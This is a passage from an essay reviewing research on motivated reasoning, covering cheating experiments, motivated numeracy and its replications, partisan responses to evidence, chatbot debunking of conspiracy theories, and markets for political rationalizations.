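Students cheated a good deal even without an excuse, and with one they cheated on only about one more problem in ten. Some of that increase came from students who were honestly too slow to press in time. In the third experiment, the researchers added problems that became longer if students failed to press in time. Students failed on 0.8 out of ten such problems when they had one second to press, and on 0.1 when they had ten seconds. After allowing for this, the excuse accounts for about half a problem in ten, which could be chance. Everyone also did the ten-second set first, so by the one-second set they had already seen the fault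 save them work.

Von Hippel and colleagues base their argument mainly on which students did the extra cheating. Students took two unfamiliar tests and were falsely told they had done well on one and badly on the other. Some then rated the test they had supposedly done well on as more important. In the first experiment, these students saw an average of 6.3 answers when they had one second, and the rest saw 4.3. When they had ten seconds, the figures were 4.6 and 3.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people who flatter themselves also mislead themselves about whether they meant to cheat.

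They found a link in all three experiments, but it explained only 2 or 3% of the variation in cheating. In the second experiment, the self-flattering students also saw more answers when they had ten seconds, 4.1 against 2.6, so they may have been readier to cheat. No one asked the students whether they had meant to see the answers, and a student who had knowingly waited to see them would have produced the same data.

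### Claiming not to understand

A person can also make a question seem harder than it is. Nearly 200 years ago, the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer described how someone with no reply to an argument can politely claim that it is beyond his understanding, so that onlookers who respect him will conclude that it is nonsense. In *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, Clark, Kerry and colleagues looked for a version of this trick among readers of research, in five experiments with 7,040 people.

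Each participant read short research summaries. Each summary had two versions, identical except for which group it portrayed badly. One described a survey in which liberals (or, in the other version, conservatives) were much less willing to change their beliefs when scientific evidence contradicted their politics. Swapping the two words can't make the writing less clear, so when offended readers call the text incomprehensible more often than others do, their confusion looks motivated.

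The details of the first experiment, with 397 people, give weaker support. Offence correlated only weakly with reported confusion for two of the summaries, at about 0.1. For the third, the correlation was −0.11, so more offended readers reported slightly less confusion. Wanting to keep a summary out of a conference correlated much more strongly with confusion, at 0.37 to 0.50. But two of the three questions measuring that wish asked whether the summary was too unclear to present, so part of the correlation comes from asking the same thing twice.

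Offence was more strongly correlated with agreeing that data could not answer the research question, or that the issue was too complex for research. These correlations were between 0.63 and 0.70 for all three summaries. The shop owner would be making this kind of complaint if she said that no accountant could understand a shop like hers, rather than that she couldn't follow the accountant's report. The complaint about all accountants is safer for her, because an accountant can rewrite an unclear report but can't easily prove that a shop's future is knowable.

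A correlation can't show which came first. Someone who already thinks surveys can't measure open-mindedness may take offence at researchers who claim to have measured it that way. A sentence that contradicts what readers expect may also be harder to follow, even for those with no stake in it.

### Mistakes on sums that anyone can do

In all these experiments, people were unsure about something, even if it was only how quickly they could press a key. Zoë Chance and Michael Norton concluded in a 2015 review that self-deception requires ambiguity. Exley and Kessler looked for self-serving mistakes where there was no ambiguity.

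Exley and Kessler had participants choose between money for themselves and a donation to charity. Some read that the charity would receive 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents, and others read 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 + 0 cents. People were less likely to choose the donation when the sum ended in a zero. When simply asked for the total, people got it right 98% of the time, whether or not the sum contained a zero. The zero also had no effect when both options were donations, so that nobody could gain by choosing badly.

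They got similar results in other ways, with more than 4,200 people in all. People were less likely to choose a donation of 200 cents if it was described as "the smaller of 400 and 200 cents" or "400 − 200 cents". People were also less likely to give to four charities after reading that a fifth would get nothing, although they already knew that any charity not on the list got nothing. Mentioning the fifth charity still had a small effect when people had no money of their own at stake.

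This seems to contradict the idea that wishes bias beliefs only when questions are hard, because adding a zero is very easy. Exley and Kessler suggested that people can create their own uncertainty by acting as if they were confused. If so, self-serving behaviour could occur almost anywhere.

However, they doubt that the participants believed anything false. It is hard to imagine someone thinking that the smaller of 400 and 200 is less than 200. Their experiments concern choices, and a person can use a weak excuse for a selfish choice without believing it. The zero may also have swayed some people who were undecided between keeping the money and giving it away, even if they weren't looking for an excuse.

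Exley and Kessler changed their account over time. Exley and Kessler (2022) studied 5,432 people and included correlation neglect, the mistake of counting the same news twice. They found that selfish motives could increase or reduce both this mistake and the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. The direction presumably depended on whom the mistake favoured, since someone who wants to keep her money has a reason to notice an error that makes the charity look better. In the published article, Exley and Kessler (2024) argue that people appeal to the possibility of an honest mistake. They describe the sums as a setting where "the scope for errors is small", whereas in 2019 they had stressed that nothing was uncertain.

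The newer account fits more easily with the thesis that hard questions make self-deception easier. If people need to be able to say they were confused, a tangled set of repeated reports gives them a better excuse than a sum with an extra zero, so their wishes should bias their beliefs more when they face the reports. The experiments don't settle whether this happens, because the problems differ in more than how excusable a mistake would be.

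In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) checked the published work for the Institute for Replication. They reproduced every result exactly from the original data and code. But some essential data on individual participants were missing and the code was poorly explained, so they couldn't fully test whether the findings depend on how Exley and Kessler analysed the data.

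Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that people double-count repeated news less often when the problem is simpler or when something draws their attention to the repetition. Exley and Kessler tried simpler problems, more attention and more practice, but these did little to reduce the errors and none removed them. Participants could already do the sum 98% of the time, so they didn't need a simpler problem.

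This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of mistake apart. If the owner misreads her accounts because they are badly laid out, a one-page summary should help her. If she still can't find the loss on one page, but finds it at once in a friend's accounts with the same layout, the layout did not cause her mistake.

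## Do careful thought and good evidence correct false beliefs?

If a shop owner has only misread her books, she should find the loss by going through them slowly with a calculator. If she missed it because she can't bear to close the shop, going through them again may only give her time to think of better excuses. Researchers have tried to learn what causes false beliefs by finding out what corrects them. Skill, careful thought and good evidence should all help if the cause is cognitive limits. But if people believe what they want to be true, clever people may be better at defending those beliefs and may explain the evidence away.

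People's response to evidence is a weaker test of the cognitive and motivational explanations than the effect of reasoning skill, because Kunda's motivational theory also predicts that people will give up a belief when they can no longer justify it. Some motivational theories predict that greater skill will make the bias worse, which the cognitive explanation does not.

### One table, two subjects

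Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. For some, the table came from a trial of a cream for skin rashes. For others, it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. One version of the gun table looked like this:

| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
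|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Did not ban them | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban (25%) but in only 21 of the 128 without one (16%), so the data support the ban. Most people instead notice that the biggest number is 223, the count of cities with a ban where crime rose, and conclude that bans are linked to rising crime. The researchers chose the numbers so that the usual shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They also made a second version with the column headings swapped, so that the right answer was that bans are linked to rising crime.

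Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Kahan and colleagues expected numerate liberals and conservatives to disagree about guns more than others do. They argued that an ordinary citizen's opinion about guns has no effect on crime, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with her group, so people with more skill will use it to keep agreeing with theirs. If Americans instead disagree about guns because they are bad at reading evidence, numerate liberals and conservatives should disagree less than others.

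The problem was hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. When it was about skin cream, people who scored in the top tenth for numeracy were right 75% of the time, and their politics made no difference. When it was about guns, they were right only 57% of the time, and their politics mattered a great deal. Kahan and colleagues estimated that among people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly, those who would welcome the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among people who had answered three correctly, the gap was 25 points.

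This became the best-known evidence that intelligence makes political bias worse. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true figure could have been quite small. Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and numeracy was about 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that crime rose. They suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail. If so, this expectation moved answers about as much as party did among the less numerate.

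### Repeating the experiment

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people in general favoured congenial answers, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. A post on the Cultural Cognition Project's site questioned whether their study was a convincing replication, and Kahan argued that such tests need large samples of typical Americans. An Australian team did find the effect. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a large replication with an analysis registered in advance, which some researchers cite as a failure to find the effect and others describe as mixed.

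In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), some of the same researchers gave 1,114 people tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them. On some subjects, though, people of both parties did much better with one version of a table than with the reversed version. Expectations they shared could explain this, as they could with the gun ban.

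The most demanding replication addressed Kahan's complaint about samples. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of Kahan's co-authors that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

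Participants were 9.3 points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy helped them equally whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, Kahan's original subject, this gap was about 19 points for people in the lower half for numeracy and about 2 points for those in the upper half. That is the reverse of Kahan's result, although the difference between the two gaps could be chance. The results resembled Kahan's only on taxes, and that could be chance too.

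Stagnaro and colleagues therefore have good grounds for rejecting the claim that skill makes bias worse in general. But the bias remained when they controlled for what each person already believed about the policy. The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. They take the remaining gap as a sign of some sort of motivated thinking. It may be, but a few survey questions measure a person's beliefs about taxes or the police only roughly, and any beliefs the questions missed would still show up as an effect of party.

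### Checking an answer that looks wrong

Even if Kahan's effect were reliable, it might not show what he took it to show. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) went through his explanation step by step in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* Suppose a liberal sees the table above. The shortcut suggests that gun bans increase crime, which she doesn't want to hear, so she does the calculation. If she is good with numbers, she finds that bans go with falling crime. With the headings swapped, the shortcut suggests that bans reduce crime, so she is satisfied and stops at the wrong answer.

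When this liberal uses her skill, she uses it properly and reaches the truth without twisting the evidence. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that she has a motive to reason, which is different from motivated reasoning. They also correct Levy, who supposed that capable people see the threat in the unwelcome table and hold back from thinking about it. The shortcut hides the threat until they have done the sum.

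Some people stop looking for evidence as soon as they like the answer, as the shop owner does when she reads three encouraging stories and then closes her laptop. Whether this is motivated reasoning depends on the definition. Kahan's definition is about giving evidence the wrong weight, so it doesn't cover stopping early. The broader definition used here includes how people gather evidence, which makes stopping early a standard case.

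Skill can also widen a gap through this mechanism, even if no one uses their skill to defend a falsehood. Suppose the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. If a person does the sum with probability $r$, and gets it right with probability $s$ when she does, she finds the truth with probability $rs$. The invented figures below assume that people do the sum 90% of the time when the shortcut's answer is unwelcome and 40% of the time when it is welcome.

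| | Less numerate ($s = 0.3$) | More numerate ($s = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is welcome, so the shortcut's answer is not | 27% right | 81% right |
| Truth is unwelcome, so the shortcut's answer is welcome | 12% right | 36% right |
| Gap | 15 points | 45 points |

The more numerate people are more accurate in both rows, but they are also further apart. In this sketch, teaching people arithmetic would both improve their answers and increase polarisation.

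The same results would appear even if nobody wanted a particular answer. A bookkeeper rechecks a total that is far from what she expected, but not one that looks about right. Likewise, a liberal who honestly believes that gun bans work would be surprised by the shortcut's answer to one version of the problem but not the other. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) report some evidence for this explanation. Among 1,000 Americans recruited online, they found no numeracy effect when they sorted people by politics, but they did find one when they sorted them by whether they had already believed that gun control reduces crime. The second sorting was by belief, although wishes may have helped to form that belief. Stagnaro and colleagues, with a better sample, found no such effect of prior beliefs either.

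Their gap stays at 9 points across skill levels, but in the sketch it grows with skill. Some people may give up trying to interpret the table and guess whatever their side would say. Such guessing should become less common as skill rises, which could offset the growth in the gap.

Better presentation improved accuracy more than any difference in skill did. Yu and Opfer also drew the data as two lines of equal length, one for each group of cities, shaded to show what share had seen crime rise or fall. People who saw the lines were 75% more accurate than people who saw the table, and the gain was the same for congenial and uncongenial results. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) likewise report in a conference abstract, *Motivated Numeracy*, that bias dropped when they simplified the problem. If people had answered wrongly only because they wanted a particular result, a clearer drawing shouldn't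 have helped so much.

### Reflective people and false headlines

People rarely read tables about guns, and most political falsehoods come as headlines. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand measured people's tendency to reflect with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Kahan's numeracy test included three of the same problems, so the two tests overlapped, but the teams expected opposite results.

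More reflective people rated false headlines as less accurate and were better at telling true from false. This held even for headlines that suited their own politics, which they should have been especially likely to believe if they used reasoning to defend their side. People were also better at telling true from false when the headlines suited their side. *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021), a follow-up with 1,973 Americans, added "hyperpartisan" headlines, which report real events in a slanted way. More reflective people were usually better at distinguishing these from ordinary news too, and never worse.

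McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook looked at a range of scientific subjects on which the American parties supposedly disagree. They found little partisan disagreement on most of them, and people who reasoned better tended to hold beliefs closer to the scientific view.

These studies are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning mainly serves to protect false beliefs. They are weaker evidence that thinking harder would correct anyone's beliefs, because people who score well on reflection tests also differ in schooling and in what they read. A partisan could also recognize a ridiculous headline about her opponents as false and still be unfair to them on every less absurd question. In the experiment on time pressure, hurried readers became worse at telling true headlines from false ones but were just as biased towards congenial headlines, so time to think seems to have improved readers' judgment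 without removing the bias.

### Thinking towards which goal?

Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter (2025), in *Cure or curse?*, propose that each camp is right about some people. More effort should help people correct their first impressions if they mainly want to be accurate, but if they mainly want a particular answer, it should help them find more arguments for it and cleverer objections to the alternatives. On this view, studies that average over people with different goals will produce unclear results.

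It is plausible but untested that the effect of careful thought depends on a person's goal. If researchers decide which goal people had only after seeing whether thought helped them, no result can count against this idea. Hutmacher and colleagues say they know of no study that controls both the goal and the amount of thought and tests how they interact. They recommend manipulating the two separately, for instance changing the goal by paying people for accuracy or reminding them of their group, and limiting thought by hurrying them or giving them something to memorise. Even then, telling people to be accurate may also make them think harder.

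*Reasoning about climate change* (2023), by Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, controlled how much participants could think, but not their goals. Participants judged arguments for and against human-caused climate change, and some had to do so under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots. People who had time to think judged the arguments more in line with what they already believed about the climate. After the researchers accounted for those beliefs, thinking didn't increase the influence of political party on people's judgments.

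So thinking helped people apply what they knew, or thought they knew, to each argument, which did not always bring them closer to the truth. A person with a mostly accurate picture of the climate will reject bad arguments more reliably if she stops to think. So will a person with a mostly false picture, but she will also reject good ones. For this reason alone, the shop owner's evening with her books could mislead her if she sincerely believes that trade always dips before it recovers.

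Little and Nunnari come closest to varying people's goals. They assigned people a side to argue, and those who learned their side before reading about the proposal moved further towards that side than those who learned it afterwards, apparently because they paid more attention to what would help them. Learning only which party backed a proposal had no such effect, so people may read about politics fairly much of the time but stop doing so when they expect to argue.

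### Evidence against one's own side

For decades after Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 death penalty experiment, many researchers assumed that giving partisans unwelcome evidence was useless or even harmful. The political scientist Alexander Coppock tested this assumption in a long series of randomised experiments, reported in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). He gave some people evidence for one conclusion and others evidence against it or none, then compared the groups, whereas the 1979 experiment had given everyone the same mixed evidence. One of his experiments, run with Andrew Guess, used evidence about the death penalty.

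Supporters and opponents both shifted their views towards the evidence they had read, by roughly the same amount, and almost nobody moved the other way. The changes were small and shrank over time, but in Coppock's study of newspaper opinion pieces with Emily Ekins and David Kirby, part of the effect remained a month later.

Evidence can persuade people on both sides of an issue even if their wishes bias how they weigh it. Suppose a study doubles the odds that a policy works. A supporter who was 80% sure should go to 89%, and an opponent who was 20% sure should go to 33%. If the opponent gave unwelcome evidence half its proper weight, she would still move in the right direction, but only to 26%. That is a shift of 6 points instead of 13, a difference large experiments should be able to detect. Coppock's roughly parallel shifts are therefore compatible with mild discounting, but leave little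 room for partisans who throw unwelcome evidence away. They are not evidence for or against a steady push of the kind in Little's proof, which affects where people start.

A series of experiments in the *British Journal of Political Science*, *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025), found a limit to this reasonableness. According to a summary on the teaching site Poliscidata, partisans accepted factual claims that contradicted their party's position unless they had been provoked. When the researchers made a randomly chosen group feel adversarial, those people were more likely to dismiss unwelcome evidence and ended up disagreeing with the claims more than before. Ignorance can't easily explain the difference, since the evidence was the same in both cases. Anger might also make people careless, but carelessness alone shouldn't move their beliefs away from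 the evidence.

### Three rounds with a chatbot

Conspiracy theories seem like the hardest false beliefs to correct, because believers can treat any contrary evidence as part of the plot. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The chatbot GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to the specific evidence that person had given. A comparison group chatted with it about an unrelated topic instead.

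Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of the believers no longer thought their theory more likely true than false. The fall was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Pennycook sees this as support for his view that people mostly lack good information or haven't thought about it. Few people know someone who can answer questions as detailed as at what temperature steel loses its strength. Kunda could say that the chatbot took away people's justifications one at a time, and that belief fell as her theory predicts. But her theory also implies that people would still want the conspiracy theory to be true after the conversation. They had two months to find new reasons for it, and on average they don't seem to have done so. In Zimmermann's experiment, by contrast,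 the effect of bad news about people's own intelligence had largely worn off after one month. Perhaps most people care more about being intelligent than about what they believe happened in the Kennedy assassination.

On average, however, participants still held their belief four fifths as strongly as before, and the experiment can't show why. People who agree to discuss their theory with a machine for a small payment may also be easier to persuade than those who don't.

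Later studies by the same group tested why the chatbot changed people's beliefs. When they varied its instructions, it lost its effect only if it couldn't use facts and evidence (*Just the facts*, 2025). In another 2025 study, led by Esther Boissin, people responded about equally well whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. In experiments reported in early 2026, with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a chatbot told to argue for the theory raised belief about as much as one told to argue against it lowered belief. Instructing the chatbot to say only accurate things greatly reduced its ability to mislead. People evidently respond to evidence, or to what looks like it, and three rounds of conversation aren't enough for them to tell the difference.

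### A video, and who is to blame

In an experiment, researchers can't easily create an event that matters to a whole country. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used one that happened by chance. A video in the "Partygate" scandal, which concerned gatherings in government offices during the COVID-19 restrictions, came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey in Britain. Onishi could therefore compare answers given before and after its release.

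After the video, even supporters of the governing Conservatives thought worse of the government's handling of COVID-19, felt less warmly towards the party and were less inclined to vote for it. Independents moved the same way. Supporters of the opposing party hardly changed, probably because they already thought so badly of the government that they could hardly think worse. Onishi argues that partisans have little scope for motivated reasoning when the evidence of serious misconduct is clear and it is clear who was responsible.

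Clear responsibility matters because defenders of the motivational theory respond to results like Coppock's by arguing that partisans accept a fact they can't deny, then dispute what it means or whose fault it is. Brian Gaines and colleagues described this in a 2007 study of how partisans saw the Iraq war. Martin Bisgaard's 2015 study of Britain during the financial crisis found that supporters and opponents of the Labour government came to agree that the economy was in bad shape, but not on how far the government was responsible. In 2019 he reported four experiments that randomly gave people good or bad economic news. Partisans changed their beliefs about the economy to match the news, but they also changed how much credit or blame they gave the government, in the direction that suited their party.

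Another example comes from Britain after the 2024 election. PoliticsHome's *100 days after the election, the true winner has emerged* reported a survey of 2,343 people, in which 59% mostly blamed the previous Conservative government for the country's problems and 28% mostly blamed the new Labour one. Among those who had voted Conservative, 62% blamed Labour, which had been in office for about three months. Some of them may have answered out of party loyalty rather than belief.

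The reply fits the thesis that wishful thinking depends on a question being hard to answer. Statisticians can establish fairly easily whether the economy shrank last year, but it is very hard to tell whether the government caused the fall, since nobody can rerun the year with a different government. Partisans seem to accept the evidence on the first question but keep their own answers to the second.

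Unfortunately, honest people would do something similar. Imagine that outside shocks cause a downturn in 20% of years, whoever is in power, and that an incompetent government has a 50% chance of causing one by itself. A supporter is 80% sure that the government is competent and an opponent is 20% sure. Then a downturn comes, and both apply Bayes' rule:

| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Government is competent, before the downturn | 80% | 20% |
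| Government is competent, after it | 57% | 8% |
| An outside shock has struck, before the downturn | 20% | 20% |
| An outside shock has struck, after it | 71% | 38% |

The supporter and the opponent both accept that the economy has shrunk, but the supporter now mostly blames the outside world and the opponent mostly blames the government. Bisgaard's studies found the same pattern, but in this example neither person wants a particular answer to be true. The supporter's opinion of the government also falls further than the opponent's, as happened after the Partygate video. Bisgaard's random assignment shows that the news caused the shift in blame. The news also causes it in this example, so that result does not show that wishes were involved.

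An honest voter should not change her general view of how much governments control the economy whenever power changes hands. In the example, the 20% and the 50% are the same for both parties. Suppose a Conservative voter believes, while her party is in office, that no government can do much about inflation, but blames the government for inflation a few months after her party loses. She has no such excuse, unless something other than the change of government taught her more about economics in those months. A survey that asked the same people before and after an election how much governments control the economy would be a better test than one that asked them whom to blame.

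The reply defends the motivational theory against the objection that partisans respond to facts. It wasn't invented for that purpose, since it follows from the limit that Kunda set out in 1990. But it makes the theory harder to refute, as it does Williams's account of press secretaries. The Conservatives' supporters didn't dismiss the video, so a defender can say that responsibility was clear, but if they had dismissed it, he could have said that responsibility wasn't clear enough. To prevent this, researchers would have to settle how clear a case is before they see how partisans react, perhaps by asking people in another country who have no side in it.

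They could then compare scandals with clear and unclear responsibility. An honest supporter who isn't sure who was to blame should still think somewhat worse of her party, as the supporter in the table does, going from 80% to 57%. A supporter who only needs an excuse is likely to think no worse of it while the excuse lasts. The Partygate video can't show which kind of supporter is more common, because it left Conservative supporters without an excuse.

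## Who supplies the justifications when people cannot check for themselves?

A shop owner who wants to believe her shop will recover has to come up with her own justifications, such as blaming poor sales on roadworks, because nobody makes a living by supplying them for her. A voter who wants to believe that his party isn't to blame for inflation has an easier time. Millions of other people want to believe the same thing, so columnists, presenters and politicians offer him reasons every day, and he can't check most of them.

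### A market in reasons

Williams starts from Kunda's point that the need for a justification limits motivated reasoning. Most research on motivated reasoning assumes that people have to come up with their own justifications, but Williams points out that they also get them from others. He calls this a marketplace of rationalizations, where a rationalization is information that someone produces or selects to support a belief that people want to hold for reasons other than its truth.

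Suppose a good excuse for the government takes a day to write, and a day's work is worth £200. No single reader would pay that much, but many readers can use the same argument, so the writer earns back the £200 once 2,000 of them pay 10p each. Writers compete, and readers go to whoever offers the most convincing reasons at the lowest price. Readers can't judge an argument before reading it, so they rely on reputation, and writers try to become known as reliable sources.

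Readers can also reward writers with admiration and with attention, which publishers sell to advertisers. Williams thinks these rewards help explain why so many people post political arguments online without being paid. Demand for justifications rises when something threatens a belief. After a scandal, a party's supporters badly want an answer, so whoever finds a good one gets unusual attention, and other writers take up the subject. Nobody involved has to see this as an exchange of justifications for rewards. They may think they are following or reporting the news.

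If Williams is right, people's own ingenuity doesn't limit what they can bring themselves to believe, because they can borrow excuses they would never have thought of. There is still a limit, because advocates also need material for a plausible excuse. After the Partygate video, for example, Conservative supporters thought worse of their party even though it had professional defenders.

### Sellers and propagandists

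Williams cites a study of American daily papers in which Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that a paper's slant matched the politics of its readers. After they allowed for readers' politics and location, two papers with the same owner were no more alike than two picked at random. These findings count against the simpler theory that powerful people decide what the public should believe and then spread it. If that theory explained the slant of the news, papers with the same owner should lean the same way.

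The theories also differ on lying. A propagandist can lie whenever he expects to get away with it, but a seller of reasons seldom needs to, and a claim can't justify anything if readers know it is false. According to Williams, outright falsehood is much rarer in partisan news than selective reporting. Newspapers with mostly Democratic readers, for example, give more space to Republican scandals, and those with mostly Republican readers do the reverse, though every story may be true. Selective reporting works better on readers who don't ask what a writer has left out, and Hagenbach and Saucet found that people ask this less when the answer might be unflattering.

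Williams also cites an experiment in which partisans accepted a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their candidate, but thought no less of the candidate. He infers that they had used the claim to support a conclusion they had already reached. That may be so, but a voter with twenty honest reasons for liking a candidate also wouldn't change her mind much if she lost one of them.

The history of American television news fits the market theory only loosely. The news became more partisan after the electorate did. Fox News's regular audience grew by about half between 2000 and 2004, while other cable news channels didn't grow, and Fox's rival MSNBC turned to partisan programmes in 2006. But the government had also dropped a rule that restrained partisan broadcasting, and cable and the internet had given people more choice. Williams accepts that partisan media inflame the divisions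 they profit from. Owners may matter more than he suggests. According to *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024), economists increasingly agree that owners' political aims contribute to media bias.

### Paying people to seem truthful

In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023), 750 American social media users sent or received messages about disputed facts. One question was whether the rate of violent felonies among undocumented immigrants in Texas was above or below 213 per 100,000, the rate among US citizens. Each receiver first estimated how likely each answer was. The sender, who knew the right answer, then chose whether to send a true or false message, and the receiver rated how likely it was to be true. For some senders, a higher rating meant a better chance of a $100 bonus. The other senders' pay didn't depend on the rating.

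A simplified version of Thaler's model shows why the bonus could backfire. Suppose the receiver expects senders to be honest but marks down unwelcome messages. If the truth is unwelcome, the sender tells it only if

$$\tau \ge \gamma \times \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Here $\tau$ is what honesty is worth to her, $\gamma$ is what a perfect rating is worth, and $\lambda/2$ is how far she expects the receiver to mark the message down. If a perfect rating is worth $10 and she expects an unwelcome truth to get 80%, honesty costs her $2. It would cost her nothing if good ratings earned her nothing, or if the receiver could look up the crime rate and so had no reason to doubt a true message.

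Senders without the bonus sent false messages about 21% of the time, and those with it did so 7.3 percentage points more often. They were also about 7 points more likely to send a falsehood when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did, even if the receiver's prior belief was the same. Senders without the bonus did not adjust to the receiver's party, although they sent more falsehoods that suited their own party. Receivers knew about the bonus and had practised both roles, but they rated the two kinds of sender as equally truthful.

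However, senders overestimated the demand for agreeable messages. They expected receivers to rate welcome messages 30 points higher than unwelcome ones, but the actual gap was 11 points, and part of it came from what receivers already believed. So writers may slant the news more than their readers want. Senders also took account of receivers' prior beliefs, as a seller would even if every customer were honest. Knowing that a falsehood suited a receiver's party affected senders about as much as a 29-point change in her prior.

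In a second experiment, a computer wrote the messages and senders only bet on which one a receiver would believe. Those with a bonus were 14.5 percentage points more likely to bet on a false message when it suited the receiver's party. Most senders were also willing to give up some of their possible winnings to learn a receiver's party when the question was political, but not when it was neutral.

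One result fits the market theory less well. In another version of the first experiment, Thaler rewarded senders if receivers judged them more truthful overall than a rival, which is closer to how a newspaper earns its reputation. This had no clear effect on how often senders told the truth, though the estimate was imprecise. Receivers couldn't choose their senders in any version, so the experiments tested how suppliers behave, not whether customers would seek them out.

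### Talking to someone with the same motive

People also get justifications from friends, who have nothing to sell. In *Are Biases Contagious?* (Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), participants were paired as A and B. A either split £5 equally or kept £4 and gave B £1. Half the Bs then made the same choice with another £5, while the computer imposed an equal split on the other half. Before learning what A had done, B guessed whether A had been fair, and earned £2.50 for guessing right.

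A didn't know whether B would have a choice, so having one gave B no evidence about A. But a B who was tempted by the £4 could feel better about taking it if she thought A had been selfish. Among Bs without a choice, 42% thought so, compared with 62% of those with one, and the 20-point difference measures the bias that temptation produced. In fact, 51% of As had kept the £4.

Other Bs first spent three minutes chatting online with another B in the same position. Some Bs also saw two quotations beforehand, one from an actor who thought we live in selfish times and one from a singer who was thankful for the good people around him.

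| Bias in B's beliefs about A | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No quotations | 20 points | 7 points |
| Two opposing quotations | 10 points | 16 points |

Talking to someone with the same temptation reduced the bias in the sessions without quotations, although each person might have been expected to encourage the other. It didn't reduce the bias in the sessions with quotations. The rise from 10 to 16 points there could be chance, but the difference between the effects of chatting in the two settings was only just statistically significant. Grunewald and colleagues ran the sessions with quotations later, with somewhat younger participants and more women. Adjusting for age and sex didn't change the result, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

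People who saw the quotations without chatting were, if anything, less biased than those who didn't see them, so the quotations don't seem to have worked as ready-made excuses. They didn't noticeably change what people said to each other either, but people who saw them followed their chat partners less. The correlation between partners' beliefs was 0.42 without the quotations and 0.24 with them, and people who saw them were more likely to go on thinking badly of A when their partner hadn't said anything against A. Perhaps a reminder that opinions differ makes it easier to treat an inconvenient remark as just another opinion. If so, a market offering reasons on every side could help people keep a biased belief even after talking to a sensible friend.

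Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel found that exchanging beliefs made people more biased. Their participants used sliders to tell each other how likely they thought it was that both of them were above the median in intelligence. People gave more weight to their partners' beliefs when those beliefs were flattering, and their overconfidence grew. The participants could move a slider without giving reasons, whereas someone in a conversation may have to explain why she thinks a stranger cheated her. But the two experiments also differed in subject, and people may be more attached to the belief that they are intelligent than to a low opinion of A.

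### Do people need reasons at all?

Williams's market depends on people needing justifications. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, argue that people believe far too easily to need them. On their view, which they call Spinozan after the philosopher, people automatically believe whatever they take in, and rejecting it takes extra effort. Distracted people misremember false statements as true more often than true ones as false. Repetition also makes a claim seem truer, even when people know it is false. In one study, repetition had this effect on the statement that the Earth is a perfect square.

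Porot and Mandelbaum complain that Williams assumes, without argument, that people need justifications for their beliefs. They doubt this is true, since people's evidence for their political and religious beliefs often seems to amount to "shut up". If they are right, a propagandist needs only a slogan and enough airtime. The complaint that Williams gives no argument is unfair, because Williams cites Kunda's evidence and later work, including a finding that voters give up a favourite candidate after enough bad news. Their doubt is more reasonable, because some of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants held moral beliefs that they thought the evidence did not favour.

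Automatic belief can't explain why people take sides. Voters hear claims from every party during an election, and if they simply believed what they heard, they would believe all of them. Porot and Mandelbaum therefore add a "psychological immune system", which rejects information that threatens a person's sense of who they are. This gives motives a role and narrows their disagreement with Williams. In their account, motives affect which claims people reject, and people believe the rest without needing support for them. An experimenter could test the remaining difference by giving partisans either a bare slogan that favours their side, repeated several times, or an argument for the same conclusion. If Williams is right, the argument should do more to keep them confident after they hear an objection.

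Porot and Mandelbaum also object that most evidence on false news comes from American elections. In four Sahel countries where false stories about the French army circulated widely on WhatsApp, people who used WhatsApp were more hostile to France than people who didn't, and frequent users were more hostile than occasional ones. Porot and Mandelbaum take this as a sign that the stories changed minds. But people who already disliked France may also have spent more time in groups that shared such stories, as Williams would expect.

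### Agreeable or trusted?

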